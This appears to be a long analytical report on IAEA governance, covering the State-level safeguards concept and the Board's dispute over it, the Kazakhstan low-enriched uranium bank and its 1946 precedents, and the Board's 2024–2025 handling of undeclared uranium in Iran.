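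Amano's defence was that he had reported what the Agency knew and that deciding what to do about it was the Board's job. This is convincing for the December decision. He did not clear Iran, and the governments had his conclusion about the weapons effort when they voted to close the file. They judged that limits on Iran's present programme were worth more than a full account of its past, and that political judgement was properly theirs to make. The defence is weaker for the road map. Amano had signed a timetable that suited the negotiations, and its fixed end date gave Iran little reason to say more than it had to.

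The resolution asked the Director General to report on the new agreement every quarter, and at any time if he had "reasonable grounds" for concern. Iran could get complete relief from sanctions within eight years only if the Agency also concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was under safeguards. Within three years, inspectors again faced questions about undeclared material in Iran.

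## The State-level concept: who decides how inspectors work

While the Board was divided over Iran and Syria, it also began to argue about how the Secretariat plans inspections in every other country. Inspectors once treated each nuclear plant as a separate job. Over about twenty years, the Secretariat moved to planning its work for a state as a whole, using everything it knew about that state, a method it calls the State-level concept. It mostly informed the Board of the change without asking permission, and in 2012 Russia and some other members objected.

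### From plants to states

The older method followed rules called the Safeguards Criteria, which the Secretariat wrote in the 1980s. For each type of plant, the criteria set how often inspectors should visit and how much they should check. The timing depended on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), inspectors aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

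Those intervals assumed that any state might already have the secret plants it would need to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon. The criteria therefore treated states equally by making the same worst-case assumption about all of them. They also listed what inspectors had to do, but not what each activity was meant to detect. The Secretariat later acknowledged that its staff had concentrated on completing the list.

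Completing the list did not reveal Iraq's enrichment plants, because they were not on it. In the 1990s the Secretariat began writing an evaluation of each state as a whole. In 1999 it drew its first "broader conclusion", a yearly conclusion that covers undeclared as well as declared material. In 2001 it began giving states with that conclusion their own inspection plans.

### How the Secretariat builds a plan

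The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) sets out the steps. A team in the safeguards department collects the state's own reports, inspection results, and outside information such as scientific articles and satellite images. The team has the same three aims for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, secret production or processing at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

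The team then carries out an acquisition path analysis, working out every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at another secret site. The team derives a "technical objective" from each of these four steps: to detect the missing uranium, the workshop, the misuse of the reactor and the extraction. The analysis concerns what the state is able to do, and the IAEA insists that it involves no judgement about what the state intends.

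Next the team ranks the objectives and chooses measures to meet them. It identifies more than one measure for each objective where possible, so that it can compare their costs. A yearly plan sets out the visits and desk work needed to carry out the measures. Afterwards the team checks whether the work met the objectives and asks the state about any inconsistencies. Committees in the department review the team's evaluation, which the Secretariat uses as the basis for its yearly conclusion about the state.

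Six "State-specific factors" influence the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the Secretariat has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the Secretariat can use particular techniques there, such as cameras that send their data to Vienna
- how well the state and the Agency cooperate
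- the Agency's past experience in the country

Cooperation and past experience leave the most room for opinion. The IAEA assesses them using facts, such as whether the state submits reports on time and issues visas to inspectors, but someone still has to decide how much a late visa matters.

### Two states with the same reactor

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, each have a nuclear research institute and one power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium. In both, the obvious route to a bomb is to remove used fuel from the reactor and extract its plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. So the team has to watch both countries for missing fuel and secret reprocessing.

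Country B has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. The old criteria remain the main basis for inspections at its reactor, and because the limit for used fuel is three months, inspectors come about four times a year. They have few ways to look for a secret reprocessing plant. They can read B's scientific publications, study satellite pictures, question the government and, as a last resort, request a special inspection. The Secretariat has to cover every plausible path in B every year.

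Country A has an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. Inspectors can visit its research institute at short notice and take environmental samples there. Used fuel is of little use for a weapon without a reprocessing plant, so if the Secretariat is confident that A has no such plant, it can accept discovering missing fuel later. It could then cut inspections at the reactor from four a year to one, an example Rockwood gives in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The Secretariat can also focus its plan for A on selected paths each year.

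Country A gets fewer routine visits because it accepts more intrusive ones elsewhere. The 2014 report gives figures for how this exchange affected the Agency's spending. The groups below all have comprehensive agreements, and the rest of the material and spending falls under other kinds of agreement.

| Group of states | Share of safeguarded nuclear material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
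| 53 with an Additional Protocol, the broader conclusion and their own plan | 75% | about 50% |
| 54 with an Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | about 2% | about 8% |
| 55 with no Additional Protocol | about 2% | more than 20% |

The Secretariat presented these figures as evidence of efficiency. A government in the last group could read them as a penalty for declining a protocol that is supposed to be voluntary. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because even a state with very little material needs some inspection, and the last group included Iran. But the Secretariat did deliberately inspect similar plants differently.

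### How the quarrel began

Rockwood worked on safeguards law in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, so she knows the subject well but is also a party to the dispute. She describes the State-level concept as an existing practice under a new name. In 2002 the Secretariat gave the Board its framework for combining ordinary safeguards with the Additional Protocol. The Board took note and the Secretariat went ahead. The Secretariat first used the term "State-level concept" with the Board in its yearly safeguards report for 2004, where it also said it would eventually extend the approach to all states with comprehensive agreements. According to Rockwood, nobody seriously challenged the approach until 2012.

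For *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, Mayhew (2021) interviewed former officials and diplomats to find out why the objections came so late. One cause was a 2010 speech in which Nackaerts, then the new head of safeguards, called the existing methods too "prescriptive and criteria driven". He probably meant to explain work already under way, but governments thought he was announcing something new. The yearly report that the Board discussed in June 2012 then described the State-specific factors and evaluation teams in more detail than before. Some members felt they were learning about internal procedures that nobody had consulted them on.

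The Secretariat's defenders point out that the information had been available. But the yearly report is long and technical, and in a small embassy in Vienna one diplomat may cover many subjects and then move to another post. Sending him the report does not guarantee that his government understands it. The Secretariat also explained itself badly. People at the Board's 2013 meeting told Mayhew that one senior official said the new concept differed from the earlier framework, while another said the two were the same.

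Russia led the criticism. At the General Conference in September 2012, its delegation accused the Secretariat of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors". Rockwood found this surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. But even without such an agreement, Russia had good standing to ask whether the Board was still in charge, because it sat on the Board.

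### The reports of 2013 and 2014

The General Conference asked Amano to report to the Board on the concept. In *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, Hibbs (2012) correctly predicted that Russia's objections would probably last beyond the middle of 2013. Amano issued an 11-page report in August 2013, and Mayhew and Rockwood both describe the response to it as vitriolic. Some states said they had never seen terms such as "acquisition path". Others suspected that the concept was a way to give inspectors the powers of the Additional Protocol in countries that had not accepted it.

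In September 2013 the Board discussed the report over three sittings and took note of it. Rockwood explains that taking note means acknowledging receipt of information without approving or disapproving of it. The Board also noted Amano's promise of a second, fuller report. Later that month the General Conference asked for that report to go to the Board "for consideration and action". Many states had objected to including the concept in the Conference's resolution, according to *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, which shared their concerns.

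The new head of safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, spent much of the following year in consultations. The Secretariat invited every member state to submit questions and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The resulting report, dated 13 August 2014, was several times as long as the first and contained a set of assurances:

- The concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not reinterpret existing ones.
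- Inspectors would use the Additional Protocol's measures only in states with a protocol in force or provisionally applied.
- The six State-specific factors were the complete list, and political considerations were not among them.
- Checking nuclear material on the spot would remain the core of safeguards.
- The Secretariat would consult each state about its plan, especially about any change to inspections.
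- The aim was not to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

The report recommended that the Board "take note" of these clarifications and of Amano's intention to keep the Board informed. So although the Conference had spoken of action, Amano did not ask the Board to approve the method in either year. Mayhew writes that governments received the second report well, including some that had been loudly critical. Russia was not fully satisfied, and that November Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, still described it as more assertive in questioning the concept than before 2012.

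### Did the Board have to approve the method?

The objectors could start from the Statute, which gives the Board authority to carry out the Agency's functions and puts the Director General under its control. A method that determines how inspectors treat every country is more than an administrative detail. Inspected states had accepted agreements that they understood to work plant by plant, and the Secretariat was now changing what those agreements meant in practice. The Secretariat's plan for each state was an internal document. It would discuss the relevant parts with the state concerned, but that state could not compare its plan with its neighbour's to check whether both were held to the same standard.

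The model safeguards agreement gives this position some support. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, accepts that the agreement's general principles allow verification of a state as a whole. But he points out that its detailed procedures deal with individual plants, which he says is why the Agency needed the Additional Protocol. Some critics went further in 2013 and 2014, arguing that without a protocol the Agency had no right to verify that a state's declarations were complete, or that it could follow up signs of undeclared work but not look for them.

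Rockwood's reply to those critics is convincing. The model agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use. When states negotiated it in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported. The Board also demanded a complete account from North Korea in 1993, before the Additional Protocol existed. Inspectors who may follow up signs but not look for them are unlikely to find any. Rockwood feared that a state without a protocol, such as Iran, could use the critics' interpretation to block an investigation.

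The Agency's authority to verify a whole state leaves open whether the Director General may design the method himself. The 2014 report argues that he may, because the Board authorises him to implement each safeguards agreement when it approves that agreement. Mayhew agrees that a technical change within existing legal powers needs no vote. The Board's practice supports this view. In 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposed reforms into measures that existing agreements already allowed and measures that needed new legal authority. The Board took note of the plan to carry out the first group, and it negotiated and approved the second as the Additional Protocol.

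The model agreement also requires some tailoring to each state. Paragraph 81 requires the Agency to consider the "characteristics of the State's nuclear fuel cycle" when it plans routine inspections, and paragraph 7 requires it to take account of how well the national accounting system works. Defenders of the concept could fairly say that governments built differences between states into safeguards in 1971, and that the Secretariat added the rigid criteria later. They could also cite General Conference resolutions from 2006 onwards that encouraged state-level approaches.

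It also makes practical sense for the Board to set the objectives and for experts to choose the methods. Planning inspections takes knowledge of reactors, chemistry and statistics, and a committee of 35 governments would negotiate over every visit to a friend or a rival.

In practice, the division was less clear, because the Secretariat itself formulated the three general aims, drawing on the model agreement, and it ranks the technical objectives beneath them. Deciding that one path to a bomb deserves more attention than another is partly a judgement about which risks to accept. The Board cannot properly supervise that judgement if it never sees how the Secretariat makes it.

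The Secretariat had the better legal case. The objectors were right that the Board had not approved the method, but they did not show that its approval was required. A majority of the Board could have instructed Amano to stop or change the method, and under Article VII he would have had to take that instruction seriously. The objectors' complaint about consultation was stronger. They obtained written limits on the Secretariat's discretion that had not existed in that form before, and a later Director General who added a seventh factor would have to explain why.

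### Information from other governments

The most bitter part of the dispute concerned intelligence. Mayhew traces some of the mistrust to the Board's finding against Syria in June 2011, after which it became clear that some members had not known how the Secretariat used information from other states, or were uncomfortable with it. The Secretariat had also called its method "information-driven safeguards", a phrase that an advisory group of experts had chosen because "risk-informed" might sound subjective. Some governments took the phrase to mean that intelligence services would drive the inspections, and the Agency stopped using it in its documents after 2011.

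No rule forbids the Agency to use such material. Article VIII of the Statute encourages members to provide information they think would help the Agency. The 2014 report defines "third party information" as whatever a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state, including intelligence and reports of suspicious attempts to buy nuclear equipment. The Secretariat said it checked this information before relying on it, had found some of it not credible, and always began follow-up by approaching the state concerned.

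The Secretariat also stressed how little of its information came this way. Each year it received about 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, compared with some 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. But a small amount of information can have a large influence. In 1993 a few American pictures determined which two sites inspectors asked to enter in North Korea. An objector could therefore accept the Secretariat's figures and still worry about who supplied the most important items.

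Tariq Rauf, who used to head the IAEA office that coordinated verification policy, thinks the Agency's reliance on intelligence helped to politicise the State-level approach (interview by Gevorgyan, 2026, in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*). A government may tell the Agency that another state is buying equipment on the black market, but insist that the Agency neither show the accused state the evidence nor reveal its source. Rauf says the Agency cannot independently verify intelligence, so it may use intelligence to ask questions but needs other evidence before going further.

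Rauf's rule is sensible, but he overstates the difficulty of checking. In 2003 the IAEA checked the Niger documents and found that they were forged, and inspectors can sometimes test an accusation by taking samples, even if they know nothing about its source. The 2014 assurances did not solve the harder problem of secret evidence, which many developing countries had objected to in Iran's case. Under them, the Secretariat would raise its concerns with the state, but it did not have to hand over the documents behind them.

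Refusing all such information would be worse, because the Agency would have to rely mainly on what states chose to declare and on public sources, roughly as it did before 1991. The Secretariat can reduce the influence of governments with good satellites and spies by demanding corroboration, but it cannot eliminate that influence.

### The method since 2014

The Secretariat finished updating the 53 existing plans in 2016, according to NTI, and has been extending the method to other states. In March 2026 Gevorgyan and Rauf discussed it as an established and growing part of safeguards. But Mayhew found that the concept was still debated in 2020, and PIR Center (2022), a Moscow research institute, examined it in connection with the risk of politicised safeguards.

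Rauf gave his interview to PIR Center, and he sits on its advisory board. He links the dispute to worsening relations between Washington and Moscow, and notes that much of the momentum for the method came from the United States, where nuclear weapons laboratories funded related work. But he does not regard the Secretariat as a tool of the American government, and he thinks the Agency under Grossi is once again seen as technically independent on safeguards.

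Rauf describes the Secretariat as free to apply its methods but "not entirely autonomous" in developing them, because it consults member states first. His example is the Additional Protocol, which governments negotiated for about eighteen months and weakened in places to protect their sovereignty. They could do this because the protocol needed their consent. The Secretariat held its full round of consultations on the State-level concept in 2014, nine years after first using the name in a report to the Board.

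## The uranium fuel bank: the Agency as owner and operator

In safeguards, the IAEA checks what states do with their own nuclear material. Since 2019 it has also owned about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. Low-enriched uranium is fuel for power stations and can't be used directly in a bomb, but more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade has already been done. The Agency must guard this stock and decide which states may have some of it. The Board and the Director General therefore divide authority over a material that governments may badly want, as well as over information.

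### The authority proposed in 1946

The American government once proposed international ownership on a far larger scale. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the State Department to seek an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants, and Dean Acheson, whose committee oversaw them. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies would keep the safer work. Inspectors would no longer have to guess a government's intentions, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would itself be a violation.

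*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left open who would direct the Authority. It suggested that a UN organ, "perhaps the Security Council itself", supervise the Authority through budgets and investigations, much as US congressional committees supervise government agencies. The charter would define the dangerous activities. The consultants expected arguments over later decisions, since some would need the consent of individual states, others would need only the consent of a UN organ, and the staff could make the rest alone.

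They wanted to spread the plants among several countries rather than rely on guards or votes to protect them. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own, and the government that seized them would still need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect a war.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with an American plan based on the report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and added punishment for violators. He wanted the Security Council's permanent members to have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but left the veto alone on other subjects. He argued that a state might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called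 the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered that month with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and on 24 July he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, explains that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. The order of events was also a problem, because the Authority was to survey the world's uranium early on, while the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system worked.

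If the permanent members had kept their veto, any of them could have cheated and then blocked the penalty. Without the veto, the Soviet Union would have placed its nuclear industry under a body in which it expected to lose every important vote. Even a better voting rule might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. When governments founded the IAEA a decade later, they left the plants under national control and provided the Agency with inspectors.

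### Winning the Board's approval

The fuel bank revived a small part of the 1946 idea. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make uranium for weapons, so it is better for non-proliferation if fewer countries have them. A country that buys its fuel abroad may worry that a foreign government will cut it off. If the IAEA guaranteed a reserve supply, that country would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

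In September 2006 NTI offered the Agency $50 million donated by the investor Warren Buffett to buy such a reserve. NTI required member states to contribute another $100 million and the IAEA to approve the bank within two years. The United States promised $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. These pledges met the target by March 2009, but the Board could not agree, and NTI extended its deadline three times.

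Many developing countries distrusted the idea of a fuel bank. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) describes their fear that the suppliers would form a "cartel" and that non-nuclear-weapon states would lose their right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had grounds for this fear, because some early versions of the idea required recipients to give up enrichment, and ElBaradei presented the bank as a first step, to be followed by an agreement on all new enrichment and reprocessing. A government without an enrichment plant could see this as an offer of fuel in return for permanent dependence.

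Russia first won approval for its own fuel bank, a reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia for the IAEA to pass on to states in need. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that the Board approved it in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. The resolution let the Director General conclude supply agreements without asking the Board each time. But the uranium would belong to Russia until it reached the port of St Petersburg, so the Agency would depend on Russia to deliver it.

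The Board approved the IAEA's own bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six members abstaining and Pakistan absent. Under the founding document, members' rights, including the right to develop their own fuel production, "shall remain intact", and no recipient would have to renounce enrichment. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, also reports that the United States lobbied heavily and that the Board's membership was more favourable to the plan than the year before.

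The voting lists support that last explanation. None of the eight states that had opposed the Russian reserve voted for the new bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. However, India and Kenya, which had abstained on the reserve, voted for the bank.

The promise about rights was a good legal answer to the objectors, but it weakened the bank's original purpose. If a state can draw on the reserve and still build centrifuges, the bank prevents proliferation only by making centrifuges seem unnecessary. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation mattered most to the United States, while some other supporters simply wanted an "insurance policy".

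### Ownership on someone else's territory

When the Board voted, Kazakhstan was the only country that had offered to host the bank. It signed an agreement with the IAEA in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in October 2019, almost nine years after the Board's decision. Dalton (2019) reported in *First LEU Delivery Expected Within Several Weeks, Says IAEA* that a second delivery was due by the end of that year. The French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom supplied the uranium. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the purchase was the largest in the Agency's history.

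The IAEA owns the uranium, but the Ulba plant's staff store and move it. *On the ratification of the Agreement* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016) sets out the terms. Kazakhstan may not search, confiscate or otherwise interfere with the Agency's property. Kazakh officials need the Director General's consent to reach the uranium, except for safety inspections and emergencies, and the plant must record these exceptions. Kazakh safety law still applies. Kazakhstan pays for storage and charges the Agency one euro a year.

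These are only written promises, and the Agency has no force to resist a seizure. The consultants of 1946 would have disliked keeping the whole stock in one country. The bank does follow another piece of their advice, to hold material in concentrations unsuitable for bombs.

### Five conditions and one decision

The Board set the conditions in advance for releasing uranium from the bank. The Director General decides whether a request meets them and keeps the Board informed. The conditions below come from the IAEA's account, and the last column is this report's assessment of how much each one leaves to his judgment.

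| Condition | Room for judgement |
|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant | Wide: he must decide what counts as exceptional |
| The state cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or by other means | Wide: he must decide how hard it should have tried, and at what price |
| The latest yearly safeguards report found no diversion of the state's declared material | Almost none: the Secretariat has already drawn the conclusion |
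| The Board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state | Little, but the answer depends on the Board's agenda |
| The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium | Almost none: he can check the agreement |

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, doubted that a Director General could judge whether a disruption qualified under an earlier draft, which excluded commercial and technical causes. The Agency does not know what fuel contracts contain, and disputes over them usually go to arbitrators, who can take years. The Board's final wording, which refers to "exceptional circumstances", is easier to apply because it does not explicitly require the Director General to decide who broke the contract. But a supplier that stops deliveries for political reasons can still claim that the customer paid late.

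Goldschmidt also thought the safeguards conditions too lenient. The Secretariat could still report that a state had diverted no declared material after inspectors had found secret material and brought it under safeguards, even if questions about the secret work remained unresolved. He wanted recipients to have an Additional Protocol, which the final conditions do not require. The final conditions are stricter than the draft, however, in requiring a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This excludes India as a recipient, but India voted for the bank and told the Board that it hoped to be a supplier.

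The fourth condition gives the Board indirect influence over requests. The Board does not vote on them, but a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue there. The Board closed South Korea's case in 2004 without a finding, so South Korea would soon have met this condition again, while Iran's case stayed open for years. Much of that difference was justified, but a state with few allies on the Board could reasonably worry about how long its own case would stay open. Iran's envoy called the bank "a new problem" in 2010, according to Fox News' *IAEA Board Approves Nuclear Fuel Bank*.

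### A request, step by step

Suppose a state with one large power reactor buys all its enriched uranium from a neighbour. After a border dispute, the neighbour stops deliveries. The state needs about 25 tonnes for its next refuelling, roughly a third of what the reactor holds.

Because the bank is a last resort, the state first has to ask other companies and friendly governments for uranium and keep their refusals. It then writes to the Director General. The neighbour tells him that the customer owes money, but the state shows him bank records that suggest otherwise. His staff cannot resolve the dispute over the debt, but they can see that deliveries stopped the day after the border closed. He decides that the circumstances are exceptional.

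The safeguards conditions take less time. The staff check the latest yearly report, the Board's agenda and the state's agreement. If all three meet the conditions, the Director General approves the request and tells the Board. A majority of governors who sided with the neighbour could try to instruct him to refuse, but they would have to do so openly and against conditions the Board had approved.

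The state next signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. It also pays the full cost of replacing what it takes, so it gets a secure supply but no discount. The Agency must notify Kazakhstan of the export at least 90 days ahead and provide details of the route at least 30 days ahead. The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel.

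This last stage could still fail. The bank holds uranium, not finished fuel, so it doesn't help the state if only its hostile neighbour can make fuel that fits the reactor. The train also has to cross other countries. The Agency has transit agreements with Russia and China, but would need them to honour those agreements during the crisis.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes a more basic objection from John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. He complained that nobody had explained why a law-abiding country that other governments had refused to supply with fuel would turn to those same governments for it through the IAEA. The Agency's ownership answers much of this objection, because it already has the uranium and the Director General can release it without asking the governments that paid for it. The objection still applies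 to transit and to the factory.

### A reserve that nobody has used

No state appears to have drawn on the bank. In 2026 Al Bayan still described a stock of 90 tonnes, the full amount planned. The Secretariat had called the bank "designed to be used rarely", so the lack of customers does not mean that it has failed, but it is not much evidence of success either. The stock may be untouched because states feel reassured by the reserve, because they find that the ordinary market works well enough, or because they distrust the bank's conditions. Showing that the bank had slowed the spread of enrichment would require an example of a government that gave up plans for an enrichment plant because of it.

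Setting up the bank showed that the United States, Russia and China could agree in advance on who should get a sensitive material, and that a host country would accept limits on its power over property on its soil. But no Director General has yet had to approve a delivery to an unpopular state or refuse one to a state with powerful allies, so nobody knows whether the Board would leave such a decision to the Director General.

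In a May 2026 interview, Grossi suggested that Iran's roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be stored safely at the bank's site in Kazakhstan, Shorouk News reported. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to help if international agreements supported it, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan’s Atomic Energy Push* (2026). But the existing agreement covers only uranium enriched to 4.95 per cent or less and reserves the warehouse for the bank, so Grossi could not accept Iran's uranium there under the bank's rules.

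## Iran, 2018–2026: from requested assessment to Security Council referral

In 2018, less than three years after the Board ended its review of Iran's past weapons work, Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. That September, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly described a site at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear warehouse. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, as it had agreed to do in the 2015 nuclear deal. The Secretariat could therefore ask to see places Iran had not declared without a special inspection or a Board vote.

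### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019. In 2020 they did the same at Varamin and at a place the Agency calls "Marivan", which Iran opened only after the Board had passed a resolution calling for access. According to the IAEA (2025), the samples from all three places contained particles of processed uranium. The inspectors did not visit a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because Iran had cleared and levelled it years before and the Agency expected to learn nothing there.

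As in North Korea in 1993, an enemy of the inspected state had identified a site worth inspecting, but the Agency's own samples gave it reason to keep asking questions. Iran maintained that it had declared everything. The Secretariat did not find Iran's explanations technically credible, and by late 2024 the Board was still demanding answers about Varamin and Turquzabad.

The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

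### The Board orders a report

In June 2024 the Board warned that if Iran kept failing to cooperate, the Director General might have to write a comprehensive assessment. It requested the assessment on 21 November in a resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). The Board asked Grossi to assess the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material, give a full account of Iran's cooperation, and address the Agency's ability to verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. It wanted the assessment by spring 2025.

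Grossi had suggested that no such report was necessary, because the Agency had already explained what it thought had happened at the sites. *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke* (Davenport, 2024) also reports that Grossi went to Tehran on 14 November and proposed that Iran stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Two days later, inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. France, Germany, Britain and the United States went ahead with their resolution anyway, and it passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by ordering more advanced centrifuges into operation.

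The Board was within its rights, because it had told Grossi what to examine and by when, but not what to conclude. ElBaradei and Amano had largely decided for themselves when the Board would see a full account of Iran's past, whereas the Board set the deadline for Grossi's report.

But the sponsors clearly had a use for the report in mind. The request asked Grossi whether the Agency could verify that there had been no diversion, and under paragraph 19 of the model agreement a negative answer would let the Board go to the Security Council. Iran could reasonably say that the Board was requesting evidence for a conclusion some of its members had already reached. Still, the sponsors said openly that the report would let the Board consider further steps, and Iran had six months to produce better answers. If Grossi had found those answers credible, the report would have worked against the sponsors.

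### What the assessment found

Grossi sent the assessment to the Board on 31 May 2025. Its main conclusions about individual places, as the Board's later resolution and press accounts give them, were these:

| Place | What the Agency concluded |
|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran used a disc of uranium metal in small explosive tests at least twice in 2003 |
| Varamin | Iran processed uranium there without declaring it |
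| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown place |
| Jabr Ibn Hayan Laboratories | Some of the uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995–2000 was still missing from the accounts |

The tests at Lavisan-Shian involved neutron sources, devices that help start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The Agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had belonged to an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Agency did not list Marivan, although Global Issues' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) names it among the three places where inspectors had found uranium particles that Iran had failed to explain.

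Most of the assessment concerned events more than twenty years old. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, it gave clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme. The Agency could not tell whether the undeclared material had been used up, was now in Iran's declared stock or was still hidden. Grossi told the Board on 9 June that until Iran helped to settle this question, he could give no assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful.

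He also brought up the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which no other state without nuclear weapons was producing. Producing it did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement, provided that Iran declared the material and let inspectors check it. The Board had not mentioned this uranium in its November 2024 resolution.

Iran's reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, pointed to the lack of evidence that Iran had diverted anything to military use, quoted Grossi's statement that Iran continued to cooperate on routine safeguards, and cited the final assessment of 2015. The argument from the 2015 assessment has some force for Lavisan-Shian, since Amano had already concluded that Iran did coordinated weapons work before the end of 2003. It has little force for Turquzabad or Varamin, because inspectors first sampled those sites several years after the Board closed the file,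 and a state's safeguards agreement covers undeclared uranium whatever its purpose or age.

### The finding of 12 June 2025 and the attack the next day

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote.

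The text, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings. First, the Board found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute, based on its many failures since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. Basing the finding on recent conduct largely answers the objection that the Board was punishing Iran for what it did long ago. Second, the Board found, under the equivalent of paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Third, it found that Grossi's inability to give an assurance raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

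The resolution takes its facts from Grossi's assessment, but the finding of non-compliance is the Board's own. It calls the report to the Security Council "required under Article XII.C", which supports the view that referral is compulsory. Yet the Board did not make the report, and promised to address "the timing and content" later, the same phrase it had used in September 2005. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reported that diplomats confirmed a referral would need another resolution.

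Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. It declared the new site, at Isfahan, to the Agency the same day, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The visit did not take place because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning.

The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks continued until 24 June. The Agency had stopped its verification work when the Israeli attacks began, and it withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. These dates come from a later report by Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

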